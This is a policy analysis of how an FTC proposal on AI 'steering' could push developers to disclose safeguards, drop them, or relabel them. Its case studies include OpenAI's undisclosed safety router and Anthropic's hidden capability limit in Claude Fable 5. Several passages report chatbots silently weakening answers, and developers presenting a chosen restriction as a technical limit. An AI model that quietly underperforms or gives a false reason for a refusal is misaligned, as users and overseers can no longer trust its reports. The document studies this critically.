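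The deletions do not show that the claims were false, because even a company with a sound plan to cut emissions had reason to delete its pages if it did not know which methodology the law required. The deletions also made it harder for critics to compare the companies' promises with what they did.

The alliance acted a year before private parties could bring greenwashing cases, and no private party had brought one by late 2025, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Bill C-15 proposes amendments to Competition Act* (2025). Like the buyers who left Congo early, the alliance responded to the prospect of enforcement. An AI developer could react just as quickly, because editing a website costs much less than retraining a model.

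The Canadian government soon turned against the provisions. In its November 2025 budget, it wrote that they were "having the opposite of the desired effect" because some organizations were delaying or undoing environmental work, the radio station CKOM reported. The deleted websites do not prove that companies cut back this work, because a company can stop talking about its emissions without emitting more. The government also blamed the provisions for investment uncertainty, so it had an economic reason to accept the industry's account.

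Bill C-15, which became law on March 26, 2026, removed the Competition Act's requirement for an internationally recognized methodology, but companies still need "adequate and proper substantiation" for claims about their business activities, according to Gowling WLG's *Legislation passes to amend environmental claims prohibitions of the Competition Act* (2026). Private parties can no longer use the substantiation rule against those claims, but with permission they can still challenge unsubstantiated claims about products and any environmental claim that is false or misleading. Gowling WLG thinks companies may now be less likely to engage in "greenhushing", or keeping quiet about their environmental performance. If the methodology rule was the main cause of the silence, companies will probably start to restore what they deleted.

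The Canadian rule and the FTC proposal share a vague standard, which makes detailed statements risky. A developer that publishes a long description of how its chatbot handles suicide, medicine and politics gives an investigator far more claims to test than one that promises only a "helpful assistant." *ICLE Comments to the FTC on AI Suppression*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that favors light regulation, warns that an overbroad approach to deception could encourage AI companies to tell consumers less. That would most hurt users who read the detailed policies, including researchers who check whether developers follow them.

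### Privacy promises and the FTC

The FTC has enforced privacy promises for much longer than it has considered steering. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so in the late 1990s the agency began using Section 5 against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies. In 1998 it settled with GeoCities, a website-hosting service, over charges that the company had misled users about how it would use their personal information.

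Critics argue that this approach rewards vagueness. A company that promises never to sell customers' addresses breaks its promise the first time it does so, while one that says it "may share information with trusted partners to improve our services" can sell them to almost anyone without breaking its promise. A company that posts no policy has made no promise to break. Since 2004, California has required commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy, but a company can meet such a requirement with a vague policy.

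The main reply to this criticism came from the privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, who argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that the agency began by enforcing promises but gradually built broader standards through its settlements. Few of these cases reached a court, but privacy lawyers studied the settlements much as they would precedents and advised their clients accordingly.

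In two cases, the FTC went beyond policing broken promises. In 2009 it settled with a subsidiary of Sears that had paid customers $10 to install tracking software. The company disclosed the full extent of the tracking in a long license agreement, but the FTC still considered the practice deceptive because customers were unlikely to find the disclosure there. In 2005 the agency had accused the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club of failing to protect customers' card data. It treated the poor security as an unfair practice, so it did not need to show that BJ's had broken a promise.

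The reply is convincing for data security, where experts broadly agree on basic precautions and a vague policy no longer protected a careless company. It is weaker for AI, because nobody has a comparable list of precautions for deciding what a chatbot may leave out, and the FTC's proposal relies on an implied promise of the best possible answer instead of on unfairness. If courts accept that theory, vague marketing would protect a developer less than vague privacy policies once protected websites. But developers who could no longer avoid liability by withdrawing claims would have to choose between a prominent notice and dropping the constraint, so a broader theory of deception could also increase the pressure to drop it.

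### What a chatbot's notice would say

AI companies already publish many warnings. The International Center for Law & Economics lists disclaimers from six of them, including Anthropic's statement that outputs may contain "material inaccuracies" and Google's advice not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice. The group argues that slogans about accuracy are unlikely to outweigh such specific disclaimers. That may be right about ordinary errors, but users who read that a chatbot can make mistakes do not learn that its developer trained it to withhold some information, such as a lethal dose.

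The FTC wants a notice to make clear that the company puts other objectives ahead of users' requests, but it did not provide any wording. For a chatbot that withholds lethal doses from users who seem suicidal, a developer could try several kinds of notice:

| Possible notice | When users would see it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "This assistant may put other goals ahead of your request." | In every conversation | Does not identify any particular constraint |
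| "This assistant may withhold drug information from people who seem at risk." | At sign-up, or in every conversation | Irrelevant to most users most of the time |
| "I have left dosage figures out of this answer." | Only when the safeguard operates | May prompt the user to look elsewhere |

The general notice resembles California's old short-form warning. It would be accurate for almost any chatbot, so users could not use it to compare products. If the safeguard affected 2 of every 1,000 replies but the notice appeared beside all 1,000, users would soon have good reason to ignore it.

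A notice that appears only when the safeguard operates would be the most informative, because it tells the affected user at that moment that the system is withholding something. For a filter, the developer can automate the notice because the program records when it has blocked something. For behavior trained into the model's weights, the developer may have no reliable way to detect that the model has left something out. The FTC might also object that users would see the notice only after paying for the service.

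Research does not yet show whether people would pay attention to any of these notices. In Todkar's *The Transparency Trap* (2026), 52 people rated short paragraphs of advice on finance, health and AI. Some had no disclaimer, and others had one in small text, in bold or in a banner at the top. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced them. Bold text at the end scored highest, at 3.40, but the differences between formats were not statistically significant.

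Even paragraphs with no disclaimer scored 3.12. Participants could not have been influenced by a warning they never saw, so their answers are a poor measure of what the real warnings did. Their written comments are more useful. One participant said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations and increased their confidence in the information. A notice about a chatbot's aims could have a similar effect if users took it as a sign of honesty. The study did not test such a notice. Its disclaimers concerned errors and the limits of general advice, and participants read prepared paragraphs instead of using a chatbot.

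Other studies have had mixed results. *Superhuman Game AI Disclosure* (2025) reports in its literature review that disclaimers often have no effect on experienced users, but that some studies found they make people more cautious and less likely to rely too heavily on AI. So neither the FTC nor its critics can be sure whether a prominent notice would correct users' expectations or be ignored.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

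Medical disclaimers have almost disappeared from chatbots' answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, sent 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They asked each question three times and searched the replies for statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice". Disclaimers appeared in 26.3 percent of replies from 2022 models, 12.4 percent for 2023, 7.5 percent for 2024 and 0.97 percent for 2025.

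The 2022 figure is less reliable than the trend because it comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which added disclaimers to 80.7 percent of its answers about mental health but only 0.3 percent of those about medication. The 2025 figure is an average of four models, two of which never gave a disclaimer. Sharma and colleagues also tested models on medical images, and reported that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The 1.05 percent figure does not match their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to 68.8 percent of its answers about chest X-rays and about 26 percent of those about mammograms and skin images. Weighting each model and image type equally gives a 2025 average of about 10 percent.

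The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor, because it does not state the model's own limits. A model could therefore stop saying "I am an AI" and keep recommending medical care without any loss of caution that matters to the patient. The researchers also queried the models through APIs, so they would have missed any warning that a company displays in its app.

The FTC proposal cannot have caused this decline, because the researchers ran their tests more than a year before it appeared. They could not determine the cause because developers do not publish the relevant design changes. Raters may have disliked repetitive disclaimers and given higher scores to replies without them. Developers may also have considered the warnings less necessary as models improved. Among the models tested on images, those that diagnosed more accurately gave fewer disclaimers. However, newer models tend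 to be more accurate, so this pattern does not identify the cause.

The study shows that safety messages can almost disappear from answers even when no deception rule discourages them. If a later study finds that chatbots became less cautious after July 2026, it will have to separate the proposal's effect from a decline that had already begun. The result also suggests that developers would resist a persistent notice in every conversation, since they let the disclaimers disappear even though keeping them might have reduced their legal risk.

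### Notices that amount to self-criticism

Companies have another reason to avoid a notice if it makes them criticize themselves. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF compare the FTC proposal to an agency deciding that a newspaper puts ideology ahead of accuracy and requiring it to either change its editorial practices or carry a prominent disclaimer. They cite a 2015 appeals court decision about conflict minerals. The SEC wanted some companies to state that their products had not been "found to be DRC conflict free", and the court objected to making a company "publicly condemn itself".

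Businesses have also fought Proposition 65 warnings in court. Federal judges have blocked warnings about acrylamide, which forms when people fry or roast starchy foods, and about titanium dioxide in cosmetics, according to Steptoe's *OEHHA’s Prop 65 Fact Sheet Needs a 2026 Update*. The law firm explains that the First Amendment bars states from compelling such warnings when they are controversial and scientifically unsettled. These cases, together with the Silent Spring interviews, are good evidence that companies will pay to avoid a damaging label.

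Neutral wording would make a notice easier to defend in court, but would not necessarily persuade a company to keep what it had to disclose, because the company cares about how customers react. A label listing grams of trans fat is purely factual, and food companies still changed their recipes to avoid listing it.

Sayyed points out that a company may voluntarily describe its design objectives in its own words, and sees a constitutional problem only if the FTC dictates the description. A developer could write that it "designed this assistant to protect people in crisis". The FTC might want it to say that the assistant "puts other objectives ahead of your request". Both sentences describe the self-harm safeguard accurately, but the developer could use the first in an advertisement. If the FTC insisted on the second, the developer would have more reason to drop the safeguard or say nothing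 about it.

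## Presenting a chosen restriction as a technical limit

A developer that sees too many drawbacks in every honest notice could keep its safeguard and give a false reason for it. Suppose a developer trained its chatbot to leave lethal doses out of its answers. When users ask why the doses are missing, the company could say the model is bad with numbers. This is relabeling, which means describing a restriction the developer chose as a technical limit.

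The FTC proposal could reward developers for presenting a chosen restriction as a technical limit, because footnote 46 excuses errors caused by "technological and resource limitations" but not those caused by deliberate steering. Users see only the answer, while the developer holds most of the evidence about what caused it.

Sayyed considers the distinction sensible, and some version of it is unavoidable because nobody can build a model that makes no mistakes. But the distinction is difficult to apply when a limit is both chosen and real.

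### Five ways to build one limit

Suppose a developer doesn't want its chatbot to help anyone grow a dangerous virus. It could use any of these designs:

| Design | Did the developer choose the limit? | Is the model really unable? | An honest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse openly | Yes | No | "We trained this assistant to decline these requests." |
| Train it to reply "I can't help with that" | Yes | No | "This assistant doesn't help with that." |
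| Filter virology out of the training data | Yes | Largely | "We left this material out of the training data." |
| Remove the knowledge after training | Yes | In ordinary use, but further training may restore it | "We trained this model to lose its knowledge of the subject." |
| Route the request to a weaker model | Yes | The selected model could answer, but its substitute may not be able to | "A different model answered this request." |

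The developer chose the restriction in every case and could describe it honestly in one sentence, so difficulty explaining it is not a reason to call it a technical limit.

A chatbot's reply of "I can't help with that" is not necessarily misleading, because most people would read it as a refusal, just as customers understand a pharmacist who says he can't sell them a drug without a prescription. "I have no information about that" is false if the model has the information. Medical disclaimers are harder to classify. A disclaimer that fairly described a weak model could come to present a chosen restriction as a technical limit if the developer kept it after its own tests showed that a newer model diagnosed well.

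Filtering a model's training data makes its inability real. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text about dual-use biology (knowledge that can serve both medicine and weapons) from language models' training data. The models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, but their general abilities were unaffected. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning (further training) on the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments).

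Later experiments support this result. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work showing that undoing the effects of pretraining data filtering takes orders of magnitude more fine-tuning computation than undoing knowledge removal done after training. In one of the cited studies, Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. Their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial chatbots have.

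A developer that filters virology out of its training data can truthfully say that its model knows little about the subject, but not that this is a technical limit, because the model would have learned virology from the omitted text. Saying that the model knows little may also be incomplete, since a filtered model can still use material that someone pastes into the conversation or that it finds by searching. Developers can disclose this kind of filtering, and some have. Evo 2's developers reported that they had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, from the genomes used to train the model. ESM3-open's developers reported excluding a large set of viral proteins.

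Filtering also exposes a gap in footnote 46. A filtered model may guess when someone asks about the missing subject, and a wrong answer would look like any other hallucination even though the developer's choice made it more likely. A joint comment on the proposal from the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia (State Attorneys General, 2026) lists the selection of training data among the ways companies shape outputs, which would make filtering a design choice.

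Removing knowledge after training, often called unlearning, is less thorough. The developer adjusts the weights until the model performs badly on the subject, but comparatively little fine-tuning can bring much of the ability back. This doesn't affect someone using a chatbot on a website, who can't retrain it, but it matters to an investigator because a developer that could easily restore an ability has a weak claim that its model lacks it.

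### The safety router in ChatGPT

Routing is the easiest of the five designs to hide, because the user still gets a complete answer. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) announced that the company would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with a user in acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The switch would happen whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said reasoning models followed its safety guidelines more consistently, so it was offering what it considered a better answer, at least for someone in a crisis.

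On September 27, a user named Lex published *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, which reported, based on technical data from the service, that ChatGPT had begun sending prompts to an undocumented model called gpt-5-chat-safety. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the next day that OpenAI was testing a safety router. In his statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", a much broader category than acute distress. The switch applied to one message at a time, and ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked".

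The Decoder reported that users received no notification and, citing Lex's tests, that harmless personal prompts also set off the router. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching*, wrote that users could not turn the feature off and that it was not particularly clear when a switch had happened. But *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a complaint on OpenAI's own forum, describes a label stating that GPT-5 had answered while the model menu still showed GPT-4o, so the notice was inconsistent at best. The post is undated, and the label may not have appeared for every user or every switch.

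On October 3, OpenAI changed where it sent conversations that showed signs of acute distress. According to its *Model Release Notes*, they would now go to an updated GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting. The company still promised to identify the active model only when asked.

OpenAI didn't present the switch as a technical failure, so this wasn't strictly relabeling. But it had a legal weakness similar to that of a wrong label on a package, because a menu showing GPT-4o implies that GPT-4o will answer, and some customers were paying for that choice. The FTC could challenge the menu under its ordinary deception test without deciding which model was more accurate, and OpenAI could correct the menu by adding a line of text while keeping the router.

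### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic came closer to relabeling in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both products use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5, the public version, relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and outputs. At launch, the classifiers sent certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and copying the model to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. The model that answered was therefore unable to help, but Anthropic had chosen to send the requests to it instead of letting Fable 5 answer.

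Goldman (2026) explained in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that users saw a notice when this happened. They would have seen no notice if they had asked for help building frontier language models. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, Willison (2026) quoted the system card, a 319-page document of safety disclosures, in which Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic would do this by modifying the prompt, shifting the model's internal activity with steering vectors, or fine-tuning a small part of its weights. The company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

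News reports differed on how the limit worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, described a silent switch to a less capable model, but the system card said Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model".

A researcher who received a poor design for a training system could have blamed the model or the wording of the request. Anthropic made no false statement about the cause, but it built the safeguard so that users would probably mistake a deliberate restriction for a technical limit. The disclosure was on page 13 of the system card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The FTC rejected a similarly hard-to-find disclosure when Sears put the details of its tracking software in a long license agreement. The limit was also probably material, because customers were paying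 twice the price of Anthropic's Opus models for Fable 5's greater ability. Footnote 40 exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity, but that exemption would be hard to apply to requests about designing chips.

Researchers and developers objected within hours. The next day Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and customers who connect their own software to the model through the API would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic therefore kept the restriction and disclosed it. This is direct evidence of how a developer chose between disclosing a restriction and dropping it, but it covers only one company and predates the FTC's proposal by three weeks. The people affected were also unusually well placed to complain. Users in a mental health crisis would find it much harder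 to organize against a hidden limit.

The notices are now fairly specific. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists the subjects that trigger a switch. The user sees an explanation, and the reply is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. These notices make Fable 5 a weak example for the Cato Institute's argument against the proposal.

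A notice can still give the wrong reason for a block. Understanding AI found that asking "What is protein?" the day after the launch triggered a downgrade. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because it did not yet have a more precise classifier. After retraining the classifier in August, it measured about 85 percent fewer biology-related switches in its own tests. The early blocks were due to both the classifier's limits and the company's decision to accept many mistakes. Anthropic acknowledged both causes, whereas a company that mentioned only the first would have been presenting its decision as a technical limit.

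In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asked the model either to do its best on a task it takes on or to make clear where it is falling short. Claude may decline without giving reasons. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in September 2025 to favor "safe completion", which it expected to make replies more transparent about safety boundaries. But these policies govern the model's own behavior, and Anthropic imposed Fable 5's hidden limit from outside, so a model that followed the constitution perfectly could still have given weakened answers without warning.

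### Errors that developers can choose

If every chatbot is the product of design choices, as Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue, no limit is purely technical. An investigator could still identify refusals and routing as choices by asking whether the developer could easily have obtained a fuller answer from the same model. This test would miss filtering, because restoring the knowledge would require a great deal of new training, so the investigator would also have to ask why the model lacked the ability.

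Hallucinations raise the same problem. The State Attorneys General caution the FTC against excusing them so broadly, because hallucinations may eventually become "abatable outputs stemming from developers' design choices". As ZwillGen pointed out, developers already choose how readily a model guesses. If a new method prevented most invented medical citations for a small increase in running costs, and a developer decided not to use it, the remaining errors would no longer result only from the limits of the technology.

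That doesn't automatically make them deceptive, because deception law doesn't require a company to fix every flaw it can afford to fix. The attorneys general have a stronger point about a developer that advertises accurate medical answers while leaving out an inexpensive correction.

Companies can choose resource limits too. A reasoning model often gives better answers if it works for longer, but this uses more computing power. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced the standard thinking time of its GPT-5.2 Thinking model. It wrote in the release notes that users preferred faster responses, and it made another small cut in February. If a competitor made similar cuts to save money and told nobody, the FTC could treat the extra errors as a resource limitation or as the result of an undisclosed decision to put cost ahead of accuracy. Footnote 46 supports either reading.

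The exemption could even make a wrong answer legally safer than a withheld one. When a chatbot openly leaves out a lethal dose, users can see the gap and may ask why, but if it gives a wrong figure, the developer can call it a hallucination. Deliberately training a model to give wrong doses would be deceptive and dangerous, but an investigator would have to prove intent.

New York State's reporting on heart bypass surgery shows what can happen when a rule excuses one cause of a bad result. In 1989 the state began collecting detailed data on these operations, and it later published death rates for hospitals and individual surgeons, adjusted for how ill the patients were. A surgeon whose patients had more recorded risk factors could therefore have more deaths without getting a worse score.

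In *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (1995), Green and Wintfeld found that the share of patients listed with congestive heart failure rose from 1.7 percent in 1989 to 7.6 percent in 1991, and the share with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease rose from 6.9 to 17.4 percent. Patients are unlikely to have become that much sicker in two years, so some hospitals may have exaggerated these risks.

But hospitals may have recorded these conditions carelessly until the forms began to affect their reputations, in which case the later figures were more accurate. The unadjusted death rate also fell, from 3.52 percent in 1989 to 2.78 percent in 1992 (Hannan and colleagues, 1994). Recording more conditions can't explain that fall, although surgeons could have contributed to it by turning away the sickest patients.

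Under the FTC proposal, AI developers would have a similar reason to record more of their models' failings as technical limits. Some of these records would be honest, since a developer that first looks into why its chatbot hedges about chest pain might find that the model really is unreliable on the subject. An auditor in New York could check a surgeon's form against the patient's chart, but a developer may have no comparable record of what caused a hedge if it emerged from thousands of raters' choices.

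### The risks of a false explanation

Presenting a chosen restriction as a technical limit replaces a doubtful violation with a clearer one. The FTC has to establish what users expected before it can show that silence about a safeguard is deceptive. A company that states "our model cannot calculate doses" has made an express claim, which is false if the model calculates them well with the safeguard off.

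The false explanation is also material because customers act on it. If they believe that no current model can do a task the company has blocked, they may wait for a better version or pay for a more expensive plan instead of looking for a competitor that allows it. The FTC could bring this case under its 1983 test even if it withdrew the 2026 proposal.

Explanations that the chatbot generates are harder to assess. A model may produce "I don't have access to that information" without anyone at the developer having planned it, and a court might have to decide whether that statement counts as the developer's claim. The case against the developer would be stronger if it had found such statements in testing and did not correct them.

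Internal documents are the most direct way to expose relabeling, because a developer usually has to write a restriction down to build it, whether as guidelines for raters or rules for a filter. Anthropic, for example, trained its biology classifier from written rules that distinguish blocked from permitted content. Steptoe recommends keeping records of steering decisions, which would help a company that describes its safeguards honestly but contradict one that doesn't. The FTC can demand these records in an investigation. Sayyed suggests that it could also find out whether hidden steering occurs by ordering companies to file reports under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act.

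Outsiders can find some restrictions by comparing models. According to Anthropic's documentation, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same capabilities but only Fable 5 has the classifiers, so a partner with access to both could quickly disprove a claim that Fable 5 was incapable of a blocked task. Researchers can also fine-tune a model if the company publishes its weights. If a little training restores a supposedly missing ability, the developer had probably suppressed it. A model whose training data was filtered would not recover so easily, so the test would confirm that the inability was real without showing that the developer had caused it.

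Comparing successive versions of a model is less conclusive, because performance can fall by accident. When OpenAI shortened its standard thinking time in January 2026, it also unintentionally reduced the Extended setting, which it restored in February. Users who measured the difference could not have told from the answers alone whether OpenAI had reduced the Extended setting on purpose.

Rare restrictions are the hardest to detect. Suppose a hidden limit affects 0.03 percent of a model's ordinary traffic. A tester who sent 1,000 requests drawn at random from that traffic would have about a 26 percent chance of triggering the limit at least once, and would then have to recognize one slightly worse answer among 1,000. Specialists who repeatedly asked about the restricted subject would have a better chance, but they would need an unrestricted model for comparison.

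In the earlier cost example, relabeling was the cheapest way to keep a safeguard only if the chance of exposure was below 2 percent. Such a low chance seems unrealistic for a switch between models in a popular chatbot, since a user found OpenAI's safety router within 25 days of the company's announcement. It is more plausible for a rare and subtle weakening of answers. Critics learned of Fable 5's hidden limit from Anthropic's own system card, and the company reversed its policy before anyone had much time to detect the limit independently. The known cases include only restrictions that someone found or disclosed, so they can't show how often relabeling succeeds.

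## What AI companies changed under political pressure

By the time the FTC released its proposal, the Trump administration and its allies had been pressuring AI companies for more than a year to make their chatbots less "woke". The companies' responses are the most direct evidence available of what developers do with constraints that a government dislikes. But most of the pressure came through public criticism, lawsuits and purchasing decisions rather than a deception rule.

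A company can change how its model behaves, its published policy on how the model should behave, or its promises to the public, and it can change any one of these without the others. Deleting a promise from a website doesn't change the model, and a new policy may take months to affect the model's answers.

### A purchasing order with a disclosure option

Executive Order 14319, which Trump signed on July 23, 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles (Federal Register, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, 2025). "Truth-seeking" means a model puts accuracy first and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers do not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless users ask for those judgments or can readily find out about them. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion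 (DEI) as one such ideology.

Vendors can meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications, test results or other documents. Under the order, a vendor that instructs its model to add a paragraph on racial disparities to every answer about crime statistics could either delete the instruction or disclose it. The FTC later proposed much the same choice for products sold to the public. The truth-seeking principle has no disclosure option. A vendor that breaks the terms and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time must pay for removing its model from government systems.

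Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, filled in the details on December 11, three weeks after the order's deadline. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which had already held listening sessions with industry, as Government Executive (2025) reported. Agencies must ask each vendor for at least:

- an acceptable use policy
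- a model, system or data card
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

Agencies may also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests, the kinds of output that filters block, and any changes made to comply with non-federal government rules. The last item could include changes made for Colorado's law. The vendor would have to disclose those changes to the agency, but the memo does not order vendors to remove them.

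This kind of disclosure burdens developers much less than the prominent notice that the FTC wants. Large developers already published most of the minimum documents, and ordinary customers are unlikely to leave because a vendor shows its system prompt to a contracting officer. The earlier cost comparison therefore predicts that vendors would disclose their constraints and keep them. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the guidance does not prohibit agencies from buying any particular model. Lawfare criticized the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts a "free pass". Agencies only have to revise those contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending them.

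At least one agency asked vendors for more than documents. In May 2026 the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) gave contracting officers a clause that bars a model's default answers from promoting or disadvantaging any political party, ideology or viewpoint. If the department finds a systematic slant, the vendor must correct it at its own expense, and the department can withhold payment if the vendor does not. A vendor with a slanted model could not comply just by publishing its system prompt.

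Two other parts of the clause make it harder to drop safeguards quietly. Vendors must test for both demographic and ideological bias, so a company that stopped this testing to avoid creating evidence against itself could breach its contract. Vendors must also give written notice before making material changes to safety policies or content moderation that are likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of the model's answers.

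Vendors send most of this material to contracting officers, so outsiders cannot easily tell what a company disclosed or changed for a particular contract. No vendor appears to have said publicly that it removed a safeguard to satisfy the order. Some observers expected the order to change consumer products too. Allyn (2025), reporting for NPR, quoted a technologist who thought companies might have to act because they could lose hundreds of billions of dollars in future contracts. Boorghani's *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness*, a repost of an article from The Verge, predicted that changes made for the government would reach public models because tuning a model twice is too slow and expensive. That is plausible for behavior trained into the weights, but a vendor could easily give the government a different system prompt.

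### Tests of political even-handedness

The two clearest responses in the months after the order were tests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published on October 9, 2025, describes a test of about 500 questions, with five questions on each of 100 topics, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model graded the answers for five faults, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, or refusing a political question without a valid reason. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored as high as 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reported scores about 30 percent lower for GPT-5. It also estimated that fewer than 1 in 10,000 ChatGPT answers in ordinary use showed any sign of political bias.

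Anthropic followed on November 13 with *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), for which it wrote 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair asked for help with the same issue from opposite sides. A model would score low for even-handedness if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

| Model | Even-handedness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Not given in the text |
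| Grok 4 | 96% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Not given in the text |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. This concern is reduced by the fact that GPT-5's even-handedness ratings agreed with Claude's 92 percent of the time, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed with one another only 85 percent of the time. A bigger weakness is that Anthropic tested Claude with its latest system prompt but GPT-5 and Gemini with none, and it acknowledged that system prompts can appreciably change the results. GPT-5's low score may therefore be a poor guide to how ChatGPT behaves in ordinary use.

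Anthropic also recently updated Claude's system prompt, instructing it to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and make the best case for most viewpoints on request. The company published the prompt, along with some of the character traits it rewards in training. An instruction to withhold opinions limits a model's answers just as a refusal does, so Anthropic added a constraint and disclosed it. The constraint does not apply everywhere, since businesses that build on Claude through the API may give it other political instructions.

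Neither company mentioned the order. OpenAI wrote that people need to trust ChatGPT to be objective, and Anthropic wrote that a biased model fails to respect users' independence. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, and Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) both discussed the results in the context of the administration's campaign. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* went further and interpreted Anthropic's training as a concession to political demands. It cited a trait that has Claude acknowledge "the importance of traditional values and institutions".

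The dates weaken that reading. Anthropic presented this trait as one of several examples it had used since early 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and it had reported on political bias with each new model since February 2025. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025), published eight days before the order, described feedback sessions with groups across the political spectrum and new bias tests already in development. The order therefore can't have been the original cause, but political pressure might have been, since Trump's allies had already been complaining about chatbots for months. The order could also have affected when and how prominently the companies published.

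The companies may also have influenced the government. A month after Anthropic released its test, Vought's memo gave "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a bias evaluation, which is the method Anthropic had used. The companies were therefore producing the kind of document the government would accept, whatever their reasons for starting.

### OpenAI's rewritten policy

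OpenAI had loosened its written policy on political topics five months before the order. On February 12, 2025, about three weeks after Trump took office, it announced a major revision of its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the new version embraced "intellectual freedom", meaning that models could discuss any idea as long as they did not cause significant harm. They would still refuse to give detailed bomb-making instructions or violate someone's privacy.

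OpenAI also intended the new version to cover every reason its models should refuse a request. The revision therefore encouraged broader political discussion and disclosed more about the remaining refusals. A single revision can count as both dropping safety tuning and disclosing it, because a developer can relax some constraints while explaining others.

It is harder to establish how much ChatGPT's answers changed. OpenAI reported that its models followed the Spec significantly better than its best system had the previous May. It attributed most of the gain to improved training and said some might be due to the new policies. This general improvement does not show how many more political questions the models answered. Tech Edition's *OpenAI moves to loosen ChatGPT restrictions* reported that the company also removed warnings that had appeared when users triggered its content policies, and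 called the change "cosmetic". If the restrictions behind the warnings stayed in place, users had less notice of them.

An OpenAI spokesperson denied any political motive and cited the company's "long-held belief in open discussion". Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, said he had not read the whole document but would not be shocked if at least its timing or framing involved some "trying to impress the new administration". Kowatek's *OpenAI pledges that its models won’t censor viewpoints*, a repost from TechCrunch, pointed to an accusation by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, that ChatGPT was "programmed to be woke". Heise's *Model Specs* linked the revision to technology executives' efforts to get close to Trump.

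Brundage's distinction between content and framing is useful because OpenAI could have written the content first and chosen the framing, such as the phrase "intellectual freedom", much later. The revised Spec ran to 187 pages, according to Kowatek's *OpenAI tries to ‘uncensor’ ChatGPT*, and OpenAI is unlikely to have written all of that in three weeks. The Kowatek repost also describes a broader shift in Silicon Valley over what counts as AI safety. Users had their own reasons to want fewer lectures and needless refusals, so OpenAI could have made the same revision for commercial reasons under a different president.

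### Meta's refusals and Grok's instructions

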